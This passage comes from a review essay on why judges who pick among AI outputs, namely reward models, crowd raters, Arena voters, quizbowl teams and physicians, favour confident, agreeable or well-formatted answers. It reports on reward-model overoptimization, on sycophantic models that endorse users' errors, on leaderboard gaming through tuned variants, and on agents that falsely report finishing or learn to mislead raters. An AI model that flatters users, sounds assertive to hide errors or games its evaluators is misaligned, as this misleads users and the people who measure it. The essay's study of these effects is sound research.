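| 1.25 (crossover near 3,000) | 50% | 62% | 70% | 74% | 73% | 63% |

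In the top row, accuracy peaks at about five samples, close to the crossover. In the bottom row, it peaks at around 30, a hundredth of the number the formula might suggest, and then declines so slowly that few people would notice. The formula also leaves out p, so if only one answer in ten were right, the crossover in the top row would still be 7, even though a batch of seven would contain no right answer almost half the time.

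The same numbers show why a very high score can be a bad sign. In the top row, an answer that scores 1.8 is right 69% of the time. Above that the chance goes down, and an answer that scores more than 3.5 is more likely wrong than right, because few right answers score that high.

A distant crossover also explains why accuracy over all problems was still rising at 8,192 samples for each of four reward models that Yano and colleagues tabulate, even though 71% of cases meet the condition for an eventual fall. With one of these models, accuracy rose from 32.6% at 32 samples to 37.3% at 8,192. On the subset of problems where they did find a fall, accuracy with the same model peaked at 16.3% with 256 samples and dropped to 3.7% at 8,192. Some of that drop follows from how they chose the subset, but it shows how far accuracy can fall.

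### Remedies for reward models

Most remedies give less weight to scores that look too good. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five copies of a proxy that differed only in their random starting values and the order of the data. They used the lowest of the five scores, or subtracted a penalty when the copies disagreed. Neither method overoptimized, even at 12,500 samples. Averaging the five scores did, once the researchers had flipped a quarter of the training labels to imitate disagreement among people. Yu and colleagues train a small network on ordinary answers to predict what the reward model computes internally, and lower an answer's score when the prediction fails, since the answer is then probably unusual. With this penalty, accuracy on the school-level problems was still 81.1% at 512 samples. Yano and colleagues fit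 two normal curves to the scores as they come in and stop sampling at the estimated crossover. With one reward model, this used 32% fewer samples and raised accuracy on the affected problems at the largest n, though only from 5.7% to 11.6%. Khalaf and colleagues study a softer best-of-n that draws the winner at random, with better odds for higher scores. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* adds a term that favours answers close to what the model usually writes, and *Rent-Seeking Language Models* recommends frequent checks against the gold score, with a penalty for scores that quality does not justify.

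### From reward models to a person reading drafts

In these experiments, the proxy is a flawed copy of a judge, the gold model, whose opinion counts as correct. A curator is more like the gold model, except that a curator's opinion may be wrong. Gao and colleagues call this difference the main limitation of their work, and give the example of a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. On the forum, Gao listed three gaps: the proxy may fail to capture its data, it may be unreliable outside that data, and people's labels may not match what they want. The post says that the third could plausibly account for most of the difficulty. The measured curves therefore show how a copy of a judge goes wrong under selection, while curators are exposed mainly to the judge's own errors.

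The same arithmetic applies whoever does the scoring. Picking the best of five samples gives a divergence of 0.8 nats, and the best of ten gives 1.4, a small fraction of what Gao and colleagues applied. At that level, a reasonably good judge will probably still gain from each extra sample, and the more likely error is overestimating how good the winner is. But divergences add up when someone picks paragraph by paragraph, so the 40-paragraph Loom essay, with five samples at each step, comes to about 32 nats, more than anything in the best-of-n experiments.

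The comparison between right and wrong answers also applies when people choose, with impressiveness in place of the score. For someone who reads two or three samples, q matters most and the crossover formula is of little use. Yano and colleagues don't let their own rule stop before 32 samples, because its approximation is unreliable for small batches. But an uneven spread can matter early, as in the top row of the accuracy table, where five samples is best. These studies didn't measure how widely wrong answers vary in how impressive they look to people. The pattern in reward models probably has a human counterpart, since the models learn from human choices, but its size could be very different.

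According to Coste and colleagues, human annotators typically agree on the better of two answers only 60 to 75% of the time. A curator's ranking therefore reflects a good deal of personal taste and chance, which makes the curator less likely to pick either the best sample or the most misleading one.

A reward model gives a text the same score every time, but a person's judgment can change. A curator can look something up, and a search that exposes a false date rules out a sample however well it reads. But curators get tired. Someone who skims the last twenty of thirty drafts has not really done best-of-30, and is most likely to notice the drafts with striking openings. Curators also change their minds about what they want. If a curator decides at the eighth draft that shorter is better, the first seven were judged by a different rule, and unless the curator goes back to them, the effective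 n counts only from the eighth draft.

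## Confident wording and attractive formatting in ratings and public votes

Reward models learn from people's ratings, so the ratings themselves are a more direct guide to what a curator will overrate. Researchers have paid people to score answers under controlled conditions, and a public website has collected millions of votes from visitors who choose between two answers. Unlike a curator, these people don't pick a favourite from ten samples, but they use the same kind of judgment, usually with as little checking.

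### Factual errors and overall scores

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had two separate groups of crowd workers judge the same 900 answers. One group scored the overall quality of each answer from 1 to 5, by whatever standards they thought mattered. The other checked each answer for ten kinds of error, such as refusing a reasonable request or stating something false. The answers summarized news articles, described products or explained how to do something. Four language models wrote most of them, and the rest came from the datasets that supplied the prompts.

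The researchers then fitted a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowers the overall score. Refusals lowered it the most, by a clear margin. Factual errors and misstatements of the source text also lowered it, but by much less. Someone who scores answers this way will often prefer a helpful answer with a false date to one that declines to answer.

Part of this gap may come from the method. The workers agreed well on whether an answer was a refusal (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement) but less well on whether it contained a false statement (0.64). Regressions tend to underestimate the effects of noisy measurements, so people may care about accuracy more than the estimate suggests. This makes little difference to a curator, because an error people don't notice hurts an answer's chances as little as one they don't mind.

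People also find it hard to judge accuracy separately from other qualities. Hosking and colleagues included some answers that a model had written to a different prompt. These were irrelevant, but their facts should have been no worse than those in the model's other answers. The workers still marked them as false more often. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people first form a general impression, which then influences how they judge each kind of error. If so, a curator who already likes a draft will probably be lenient about its facts.

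*Style Over Substance*, by Wu and Aji, compared how crowd workers, experts and language models judged answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors were rated higher than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. When judges scored several qualities separately instead of giving a single verdict, the language models judged accuracy much better, but the crowd workers did not improve significantly.

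In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, workers who went through the error list before giving an overall score gave scores that followed the marked errors more closely. However, a checklist only reminds people to count the errors they find and doesn't help them find more.

### Errors that an assertive tone conceals

In their second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models instructions about style that the workers reading the answers couldn't see. One told the model to respond authoritatively, as if it knew the topic very well, and another to respond cautiously, as if it didn't. Two more asked for short, simple words or for long, technical ones. A third group of workers rated how assertive and how complex each answer was, and their ratings confirmed that the instructions had worked.

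The instructions could also have changed how many errors the answers actually contained. To find out, the authors checked 300 of the answers themselves and used their marks as expert labels. The table leaves out cases where the model refused to answer.

| Hidden instruction | Answers the workers marked as false | Answers the authors marked as false |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
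| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple words | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex words | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The workers missed most of the errors in four of the five rows. Even if every error they marked was real, they accepted roughly 79% of the wrong answers written without a style instruction, 43% of the cautious ones and 91% of the assertive ones. Their false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs accepted as right, was therefore about twice as high for assertive answers as for cautious ones. These shares are approximate because the authors checked only some of the answers the workers saw.

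The instructions told workers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. But workers earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, and their median pay was just over £13 an hour, so a typical worker probably spent less than three minutes on two answers and the whole list of errors. A curator skimming drafts may well spend less time.

The workers also marked cautious answers as false about three times as often as assertive ones, although the authors found errors in half as many cautious answers as assertive ones. Someone who relied on the workers' judgments to avoid mistakes would choose the assertive answers and end up with more mistakes, so selection does harm from the start.

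The workers judged about 300 answers of each kind, but the authors checked only about 60 of each, so the second half of that comparison is much less certain. The difference between 12.5% and 24.6% comes to roughly eight answers and could be chance. The cautious answers were also shorter, which left them fewer chances to be wrong. When one model had to answer cautiously, it responded to a question about making sloe gin by writing that it didn't know much about sloe gin, and explained how to make ordinary gin. That answer avoided errors partly by not addressing the question. A reader may be right to prefer an assertive answer if its recipe works.

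Assertiveness correlated strongly with overall quality scores (0.68), and complexity somewhat less (0.53). The correlations don't show which way the influence runs. Raters may like an answer because it sounds confident, or they may hear confidence in an answer they already like. Complexity may have been a useful sign, since the authors found fewer factual errors in complex answers than in simple ones, though the workers' marks showed no such difference. A curator who favored complex answers might therefore have done slightly better than chance in this experiment, while one who favored confident answers would have done worse.

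The experiment most closely resembles a curator prompting for an authoritative tone, which is a case of causal Goodhart. It is weaker evidence about choosing among samples from a single prompt, where the more confident sample might be confident for a good reason. Hosking and colleagues did find that workers marked fewer errors in assertive answers whether or not an instruction had produced the tone. But this finding also relies on the workers' own error marks, so it shows how people react to confidence and doesn't show how often that confidence is justified.

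### Answers that agree with the reader

Readers also favour answers that repeat what they already believe. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues studied this in 2023 with five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sharma's team found that answers matching the user's stated view often get higher preference ratings, and that training for those ratings can make a model less truthful. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user's mistake to a correct one.

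This bias depends on what the reader believes, unlike a taste for confidence. Suppose a reader is wrong about who signed a treaty, and one sample in ten makes the same mistake. The chance of seeing the error repeated is 10% if they read one sample, 41% if they read five and 65% if they read ten. If they always keep a sample that agrees with them, reading more samples makes them more likely to end up with a false one. It also makes them more convinced that they are right, since the model seems to have reached the same conclusion independently. janus's essay drifted towards its curator's ideas in much the same way, although janus was aware of it.

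Wu and colleagues also describe a 2026 study in *Science* by Myra Cheng and colleagues, which found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, people preferred and trusted the assistants that validated them, even though such advice made them less willing to repair a quarrel. Personal advice rarely has one correct answer, so the study provides little evidence about accuracy, but it shows that people still like agreement from recent models.

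In another 2026 study, Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues trained five models, including GPT-4o, to sound warmer. On tasks where mistakes have consequences, the warmer versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals. They also endorsed false beliefs more often, particularly when the user sounded sad. Their scores on standard tests stayed the same, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the change. In the 2023 experiment, an assertive style mainly affected how many errors people noticed, while in this study the change in style also increased the number of errors.

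Wu and colleagues, whose review runs to October 2026, found few comparable measurements of the newest models, so it is hard to say whether people still miss as many errors in confident answers as they did in 2023. Missed errors probably matter less now on ordinary questions. By the earlier formula for choosing between two samples, a judge who prefers the right answer to a wrong one only 40% of the time lowers accuracy by 3.2 percentage points if the model is right 80% of the time, and by 0.4 points if it is right 98% of the time. On questions hard enough that a strong model is right only half the time, the same judge lowers accuracy by 5 points.

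### A public vote as a pick between two samples

Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It was later renamed LMArena, and has been called Arena since early 2026. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. Each vote is like best-of-two sampling with a person as the judge, except that the two answers come from different models. Visitors write their own prompts, so some know enough to catch a mistake, but they don't have to check.

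The site turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model a strength, β, and assumes that the log-odds of A beating B equal βA − βB. A model therefore gains more from beating a strong opponent than a weak one. On the site's scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons, and a 50-point lead about 57%.

One vote applies very little selection pressure, about 0.2 nats. The pressure builds up when developers train on the votes or use them to decide which version of a model to release. Developers care a great deal about the ranking, and a preference too slight for any single voter to notice can move a model up many places.

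### Correcting votes for style

In 2024, people who used the models for work were puzzled to see GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, rank so high, and Claude so low. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, tested whether the style of the answers explained it. They added style to the regression as if it were another contestant with its own strength. With length alone, the formula becomes

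log-odds that A wins = βA − βB + γ · (LA − LB) / (LA + LB),

where LA and LB are the lengths of the two answers and γ measures how much voters favour the longer one, whoever wrote it. Dividing by the combined length makes the comparison proportional. The formula treats answers of 500 and 520 tokens as nearly equal, with a difference of 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. Li and colleagues added similar terms for the numbers of headings, lists and passages in bold.

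Length had by far the largest effect. With all four corrections, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place.

Style control removes the effect of anything correlated with length, including qualities that deserve a voter's approval. A step-by-step solution, for example, is longer than a bare answer and often better. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limit and hope to run randomized trials of the effects of length and formatting. Style control therefore gives an alternative estimate of quality, and the true ranking may lie between the corrected and uncorrected ones.

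In April 2025 the site tried the same with emojis and tone, using a language model to classify each answer's tone from very negative to very positive. Arena reported that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, as often as a model with a 100-point lead would win. Neutral answers lost to every tone except mildly negative. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some visitors ask a model to insult them. These figures don't control for quality, so cheerful answers may win partly because they are better in other ways.

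None of these corrections measures assertiveness. The instructions for classifying tone describe a neutral answer as calm and factual and a very positive one as enthusiastic and cheerful, so a fully certain answer can still count as neutral. Assertiveness, which hid errors from crowd workers in 2023, is harder to count than headings, and it still affects the score.

Developers can also exploit the features that the site does count. *From Lists to Emojis*, a 2025 study of format biases, found that models can climb rankings such as this one by using the lists, links, bold text and emojis that voters like. It also found that training can produce a strong bias even when fewer than 1% of the comparisons carry it.

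### The version of Llama 4 made for voters

In early April 2025, Meta's new Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on the site. Users who tried the model were confused because it seemed worse than others ranked below it. The ranked version, which had "Experimental" in its name and which Meta had tuned for conversation, was different from the one people could download.

The site responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the comparisons and adding the downloadable version to the ranking. In a statement that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced, the site described the experimental version as "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It said that Meta should have made this clearer and had not interpreted the site's policy the way the site expected.

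When the site later corrected for tone and emojis as well as formatting, the experimental Maverick and xAI's Grok 3 dropped in rank, while the plainer Claude 3.7 rose. This supports the suspicion that voters had rewarded Maverick's style, although the correction has the same weakness as before and can't show that style was all they rewarded. In Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme this is causal Goodhart, since Meta raised the proxy by adjusting the model to it. It would be adversarial only if Meta had intended to mislead voters, and the site's statement attributed the problem to a misreading of its policy.

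### Publishing the best of many variants

Shortly afterwards, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the Llama 4 episode was part of a wider problem. They examined 2 million comparisons of 243 models and found that some developers tested many private variants on the site and published only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4, or 43 including those that handle images, and Google tested 10. Choosing among variants in this way is best-of-n selection, with whole models in place of samples and the site's voters as the judge.

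The highest of several scores usually overstates the winning model's quality because it is partly due to luck in the voting. To show that luck alone can affect scores, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

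*The Leaderboard Illusion* is less convincing when it simulates testing larger numbers of variants. It says in one place that testing 10 variants raises the best score by about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 raises it by about 50. The best of 10 draws from a normal curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 is 1.87 above it, so the two statements would need variants whose scores have standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena's operators objected that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily, and they seem to be right.

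LMArena put the gain at about 11 points for 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. After 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, the standard error is about 6 points, so the luckiest of 50 identical models would score about 14 points too high. The gain is larger with fewer votes. The duplicate models had margins of error of around 21 points, and the best of 27 such copies would score about 21 points too high. LMArena also replied, correctly, that the difference between the two copies fell within those margins, but a published ranking still puts one above the other.

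The operators' main defence is that the inflation disappears as new visitors vote on the released model. New votes do correct for luck. But if a variant won because it was friendlier or wrote longer answers, later visitors will probably like it for the same reasons, and its score will hold up whether or not its answers are more accurate. New votes can't remove this gap between what voters like and what is true, which is a larger worry than luck for anyone choosing by appearance.

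How serious this is depends on what the ranking should measure. According to The Decoder, the operators argued on X that if testing helps models suit the preferences of millions of people, "that's a positive thing". This argument is reasonable for chatbots used for company or entertainment, where whether people like the chatbot is most of the point, but it is a poor one for someone who uses the ranking to find out which model gives correct answers.

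Singh and colleagues also fine-tuned models on different mixtures of data, raising the share from Arena from 0% to 70%. Against the same opponent, the win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from the site's prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objected that the test has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as judge, so it doesn't measure human votes. That is a fair objection, though Singh and colleagues report a 98.6% correlation between the test's results and the site's ranking. This pattern of gains is what one would expect when training improves a model's fit to the proxy more than its general ability.

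The two sides also disagreed about whether private testing was fair. Singh and colleagues wrote that only a few favoured companies knew they could test privately, and found no academic laboratory doing so in the first three months of 2025. LMArena replied that its policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to everyone. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since 8 of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere, which enters its own models, and LMArena had said it had helped Cohere test nine models that year.

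### Arena in 2026

Singh and colleagues' first recommendation was to publish every score, including those of private variants, but Arena has not adopted it. Its policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets developers test several variants anonymously, see the results in private and withdraw a variant before its score settles. Since September 2025, Arena has labelled any model it tested before release "preliminary" until enough new votes come in. This corrects for lucky scores in testing, but not for developers selecting the variants that most appeal to voters.

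Correcting for style has become routine. According to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, the text ranking showed the style-controlled version by default in October 2026. For the ranking of models that search the web, the site's operators went back to uncorrected votes in August 2025 after noticing that style has different effects there. This suggests that voters' taste for length depends on what they came for. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking that corrects for length, formatting and how long an answer takes to load.

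Arena continues to find biases that have nothing to do with the text. In March 2026 it began turning a tenth of ordinary chats into comparisons partway through. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena corrected for both. Someone reading drafts alone has no such correction, and may well prefer whichever draft comes first or sounds most like the text they have already accepted. In Loom, a preference for the familiar would add to the drift the model already produces.

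Arena now sells detailed evaluations to companies whose models it ranks, and it raised $200 million in October 2026 at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). The company describes itself as a neutral third party. Its income gives it a reason to keep developers happy, but also to protect the credibility of the ranking they pay for.

Arena's newer rankings rely less on what visitors say they like. Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, ranks AI agents partly by what happens during a task, such as whether the user downloads the resulting file or has to ask again. In October, Arena added an Alignment Index, which tracks how often agents act without permission, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely report that they have finished. Votes on the final message would tend to reward false reports of success, because a quick reader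 would approve of them.

Some of these measurements use a language model as the judge. Feuer et al. (2025), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, found that AI judges put style ahead of factual accuracy and safety, and that their preferences did not correlate with concrete measures of knowledge. Arena gives its AI judge a narrower task, which is to decide whether each command an agent runs failed because of the agent's mistake. The judge can often tell from the command's output.

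## Expert players choosing among AI answers in a trivia tournament

Crowd workers and Arena visitors often judge answers on subjects they know little about. A curator who knows the subject may be harder to impress. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied knowledgeable people choosing among AI answers in quizbowl, a team academic trivia game. They held two tournaments in June 2025, one in person and one online. The 23 players, in nine teams, had competed for 3.2 years on average, and several had appeared on national game shows. They worked with 16 AI agents that entrants in an open competition had built on models such as GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. Over 24 games, the teams made 1,440 decisions about whether to adopt an AI answer.

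### How a bonus round works

Before a game, each team of up to three people picks two AI agents, which it knows only by nicknames. Two teams then race to answer a question, and the team that gets it right earns three short bonus questions on a common theme. Each bonus question follows the same steps.

1. The moderator reads the question, and the players confer and commit to a guess without help. Nobody tells them whether it is right.
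2. The players see a guess from each of their two AI agents, with a confidence score and a short explanation.
3. The players discuss the guesses and give a final answer. They can keep their own, adopt an AI's or offer a new one.

Only the final answer earns points, but the researchers also record the first guess, so they can see what the AI answers changed. In one bonus, the team had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, and it correctly guessed nitrogen. An agent nicknamed RodeRunner gave carbon with 93% confidence, after sound reasoning but faulty arithmetic. The other agent, Magicarp, gave nitrogen with 87% confidence, and the team kept its guess. If the team had followed the more confident agent, it would not have earned the points.

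Choosing among three answers applies very little selection pressure, at most about 0.4 nats. The answers are usually a name or a few words, so any eloquence is in the explanations.

The teams' first guesses were right 42.8% of the time, compared with 59.4% for a randomly chosen AI answer and 81.7% for the teams' final answers. The team or at least one of the two AIs had the right answer at first in 81.2% of cases. The final answers did slightly better than that because reading the suggestions sometimes led the players to a new answer. Choosing among the answers clearly helped, and the teams passed over few of the right ones.

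### Missed help and misleading answers

Gor and colleagues count two kinds of mistake. A team misses help when it keeps a wrong first guess even though an AI's output contains the right answer. This happened in about 39 of 998 cases (3.9%). A team is misled when it gives up a correct first guess for an AI's wrong answer. This happened in about 11 of 666 cases (1.7%).

The two denominators, 666 and 998, add up to 1,664, but the dataset has only 1,440 decisions. A first guess is either right or wrong, so no decision can belong to both groups, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Many of the cases also gave the team little chance to go wrong. In at least 359 of the 666, both AIs gave the same right answer as the team. In 820 of the 998, the team was unsure or had no guess, so it had no firm answer to stick with.

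When neither AI supported a team's guess, teams kept a wrong guess 2.0% of the time (19 of 967) and abandoned a right one 12.9% of the time (8 of 62). For teams that were confident in their first guess, the figures were 8.3% and 8.9%. The last figure rests on only 56 cases, but it is good evidence that knowledge protects players from being misled by wrong AI answers. The players usually rejected those answers even though they came with confidence scores and explanations.

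### When one AI agrees with a wrong guess

Teams did much worse when one AI repeated their wrong guess and the other had the right answer. They missed the right answer in 64.5% of these cases, and confident teams missed it in 81.0%. There were only 31 such cases, but they account for about 20 of the 39 missed opportunities. Gor and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to information that fits one's existing beliefs.

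But keeping the guess was often a reasonable bet, so some of what looks like bias comes from following a sensible rule. The paper's figures imply that when the AIs disagreed, one of them supported a right guess in at least 183 cases, while in 31 cases one supported a wrong guess and the other was right. A team that always sided with the AI that agreed with it would therefore have been right about six times out of seven when the choice mattered. The teams did better than that, since they changed their minds in 11 of the 31 cases and hardly ever abandoned a right guess that an AI supported.

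Studies in medicine show the same tendency to favour agreement. In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) had 81 laypeople read descriptions of symptoms, choose one of three diagnoses and then hear a scripted AI recommendation. The participants changed their diagnosis 45.7% of the time when the AI contradicted them and 1.2% of the time when it agreed. The researchers didn't score any diagnosis as correct, so the experiment doesn't show how often participants kept a wrong diagnosis after the AI agreed with it.

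In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues asked 28 pathology specialists to estimate the share of tumor cells in tissue images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. When the AI made an error similar to their own, the specialists rated their confidence at 3.87 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.24 when the AI's estimate was far from theirs. They also appeared to give the AI's estimate more weight when it was close to their own, although the influence of two nearly equal numbers is hard to separate.

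Agreement among answers is even weaker evidence of accuracy when a curator reads several samples from one model. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (2025), some participants who saw ten outputs for the same factual question took consistency among them as a sign of accuracy. Consistency is some evidence of accuracy, since a model that is guessing tends to vary its answers, but all ten samples can repeat a mistake the model learned in training.

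### How teams chose when the answers conflicted

An author with trivia experience watched recordings of the games and noted the reasons players gave for their choices. The breakdown of these reasons covers 682 cases in which the team revised its first answer. In each case, the two AIs either disagreed with each other or agreed on an answer different from the team's guess, and at least one of the three answers was right.

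In 375 of these cases, the team adopted an answer that both AIs had given, and it was always right. This is partly because the breakdown excludes cases where the team and both AIs were all wrong. The table covers the other 307 cases in the breakdown.

| How the team chose | Share of choices | Approximate number | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own knowledge | 75.2% | 231 | 90.9% |
| An AI's explanation | 9.8% | 30 | 83.3% |
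| Apparently at random | 7.2% | 22 | 50.0% |
| An AI's reputation | 4.2% | 13 | 69.2% |
| An AI's stated confidence | 3.6% | 11 | 54.5% |

Choosing answers by stated confidence worked about as well as choosing at random, though 54.5% is only six right answers out of 11. Gor and colleagues also found that confidence scores were close to useless for deciding between the team's answer and an AI's when they disagreed. The 16 agents produced their scores in different ways, so 90% from one agent didn't mean the same as 90% from another. In an earlier round, after an opening clue about a large-headed man in a colourful top hat, an agent answered Willy Wonka with 90% confidence. The right answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute the agent.

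The high accuracy of choices based on a team's own knowledge doesn't show that knowledge would have worked as well in the other cases. Teams presumably relied on knowledge when they had some, and turned to explanations or confidence when they didn't. The table also leaves out every team that kept its first guess, including all the players who rejected a right answer because of what they thought they knew.

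People without relevant knowledge can do much worse. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), when the model gave no explanation or sources, participants agreed with wrong answers 78.2% of the time and with right answers only 67.2% of the time. The researchers attribute this pattern to their deliberate choice of questions that most people get wrong. But a curator may face similar questions, since people often ask a model about things they would get wrong themselves.

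The players also wanted to win, but motivation alone is unlikely to explain their success. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that AI advice made people less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate.

The tournament's agents ranged from 30% to 80% accuracy on questions that the writers had designed to exploit the weaknesses of AI. Newer, stronger agents would give fewer wrong answers, but their remaining errors might be on questions that the players couldn't judge either.

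### What made an explanation convincing

Gor and colleagues measured 57 features of the AI explanations, from length and readability to the quality of the reasoning. They tested how well each feature alone predicted whether the AI was right and which of two explanations the players would side with.

GPT-4o's ratings were the best predictors of correctness. Its rating of whether the explanation showed an understanding of the question predicted correctness with 76% accuracy, and its rating of logical coherence did so with 72%. Neither rating predicted the players' choices well. Those depended more on whether the explanation contained quotation marks (70%) and how closely its wording resembled the question's (63% to 66%), which are weak indicators of correctness.

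This is the tournament's best evidence that readers favor text for its appearance, but it has weaknesses. GPT-4o may have known many of the answers, in which case its ratings of understanding partly reflect whether it agreed with them. The players may also have picked answers they recognized, regardless of how the explanations looked. Quotations can also be useful, because they show the reader which clue to check. Among the leading features, only the rating of whether an explanation cited specific clues predicted both correctness and the players' choices.

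One team benefited from checking a clue this way. Magicarp had repeated the players' guess with 95% confidence, while another agent gave a different answer with 80%. A player said they trusted the other agent's citation more because it came from the question itself. The team switched to the other agent's answer, which was correct.

How much an explanation helps seems to depend on the task. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 people visual puzzles. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Adding an explanation did not improve accuracy (48.8%) but made them more confident. On logic questions from a law school admission test, a language model's explanations raised accuracy to 72.5%, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only its answer. Readers can check a verbal argument against the question,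 but checking a verbal account of a visual pattern is probably harder. Even with explanations, people corrected fewer than half of the AI's errors on the logic questions.

Developers can also write explanations that make players more likely to accept an agent's answers. Das and Provath (2026), in *Task-Specific Multimodal Question Answering Agents via Confidence Calibration and Incremental Reasoning*, describe an agent for the 2026 competition, which measured, among other things, how often the human captain accepted an agent's answers. They noticed that long or hedged explanations made people less willing to accept an answer, so they kept explanations short and used a confidence score to express doubt. This may well have helped captains check answers quickly. But it optimizes for acceptance, and readers who dislike hedging, like the crowd workers who overlooked errors in assertive answers,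 may lose a useful warning.

### Practice and feedback

The teams improved as they played. Wrong answers in the bonus rounds fell from 28% to 18%. When the two AI agents disagreed, teams picked the right one 27.1% of the time at first and 75.0% later, with the clearest gains on the hardest questions. Learning may not explain all of this improvement, because each game had its own theme and some themes suited the players or the agents better. The teams also chose their agents before each game and tended to choose the better ones, so later choices may have been easier.

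Learning of this kind requires feedback, which the tournament supplied through the score. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed reasoning questions with an AI that argued either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the accurate AI 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21%. Without that feedback, the inaccurate AI persuaded them 48% of the time, and the accurate one did no better, at 38%. Most curators, like Loom users, are closer to the condition without feedback.

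### Experts in other fields

Expertise protected physicians from wrong AI answers less reliably than it protected the trivia players. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions alone, read an AI's answer with its cited sources, and then gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but they kept their original answer in only 64.6% of the 48 cases where they had been right and the AI wrong. They kept it in 23 of 25 cases when no source seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 when one did.

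These groups are small, and the physicians judged for themselves whether a source supported the answer, so some may have judged generously because they already believed the answer. Still, the result complicates the advice to prefer explanations that cite evidence. It is easier for a quizbowl player to compare a quotation with a question of a few sentences than for a physician to decide whether a passage about the right disease proves the diagnosis.

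In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on the critical use of AI each diagnosed six cases. Those whose AI advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73.3%, while those with error-free advice scored 84.9%. The physicians were free to ignore the AI, but about 70% consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

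Experience helps people resist wrong AI suggestions, but only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust in the system. When later suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

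## Judges who cannot read the source

A radiologist who receives a wrong suggestion can still check it against the image. Someone who asks a language model about a long contract or report often has only the answer, because they asked to avoid reading the document. If they generate several answers and keep the most convincing one, they have little way to tell whether it is correct.

Researchers have studied this situation using QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about stories and articles that average about 5,000 tokens. Several people read each passage without a time limit to establish the right answers, so researchers can score judges who haven't read it. In the experiments below, a judge usually reads a model's argument, then chooses between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one.

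### More approval without more right answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues distinguish three kinds of reward in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024, published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025). The oracle reward depends on whether an output is correct. The human reward depends on whether a person with limited time approves of it. The training reward comes from an automatic stand-in for such people, usually a reward model. Correctness is the target, and the other two rewards are proxies for it.

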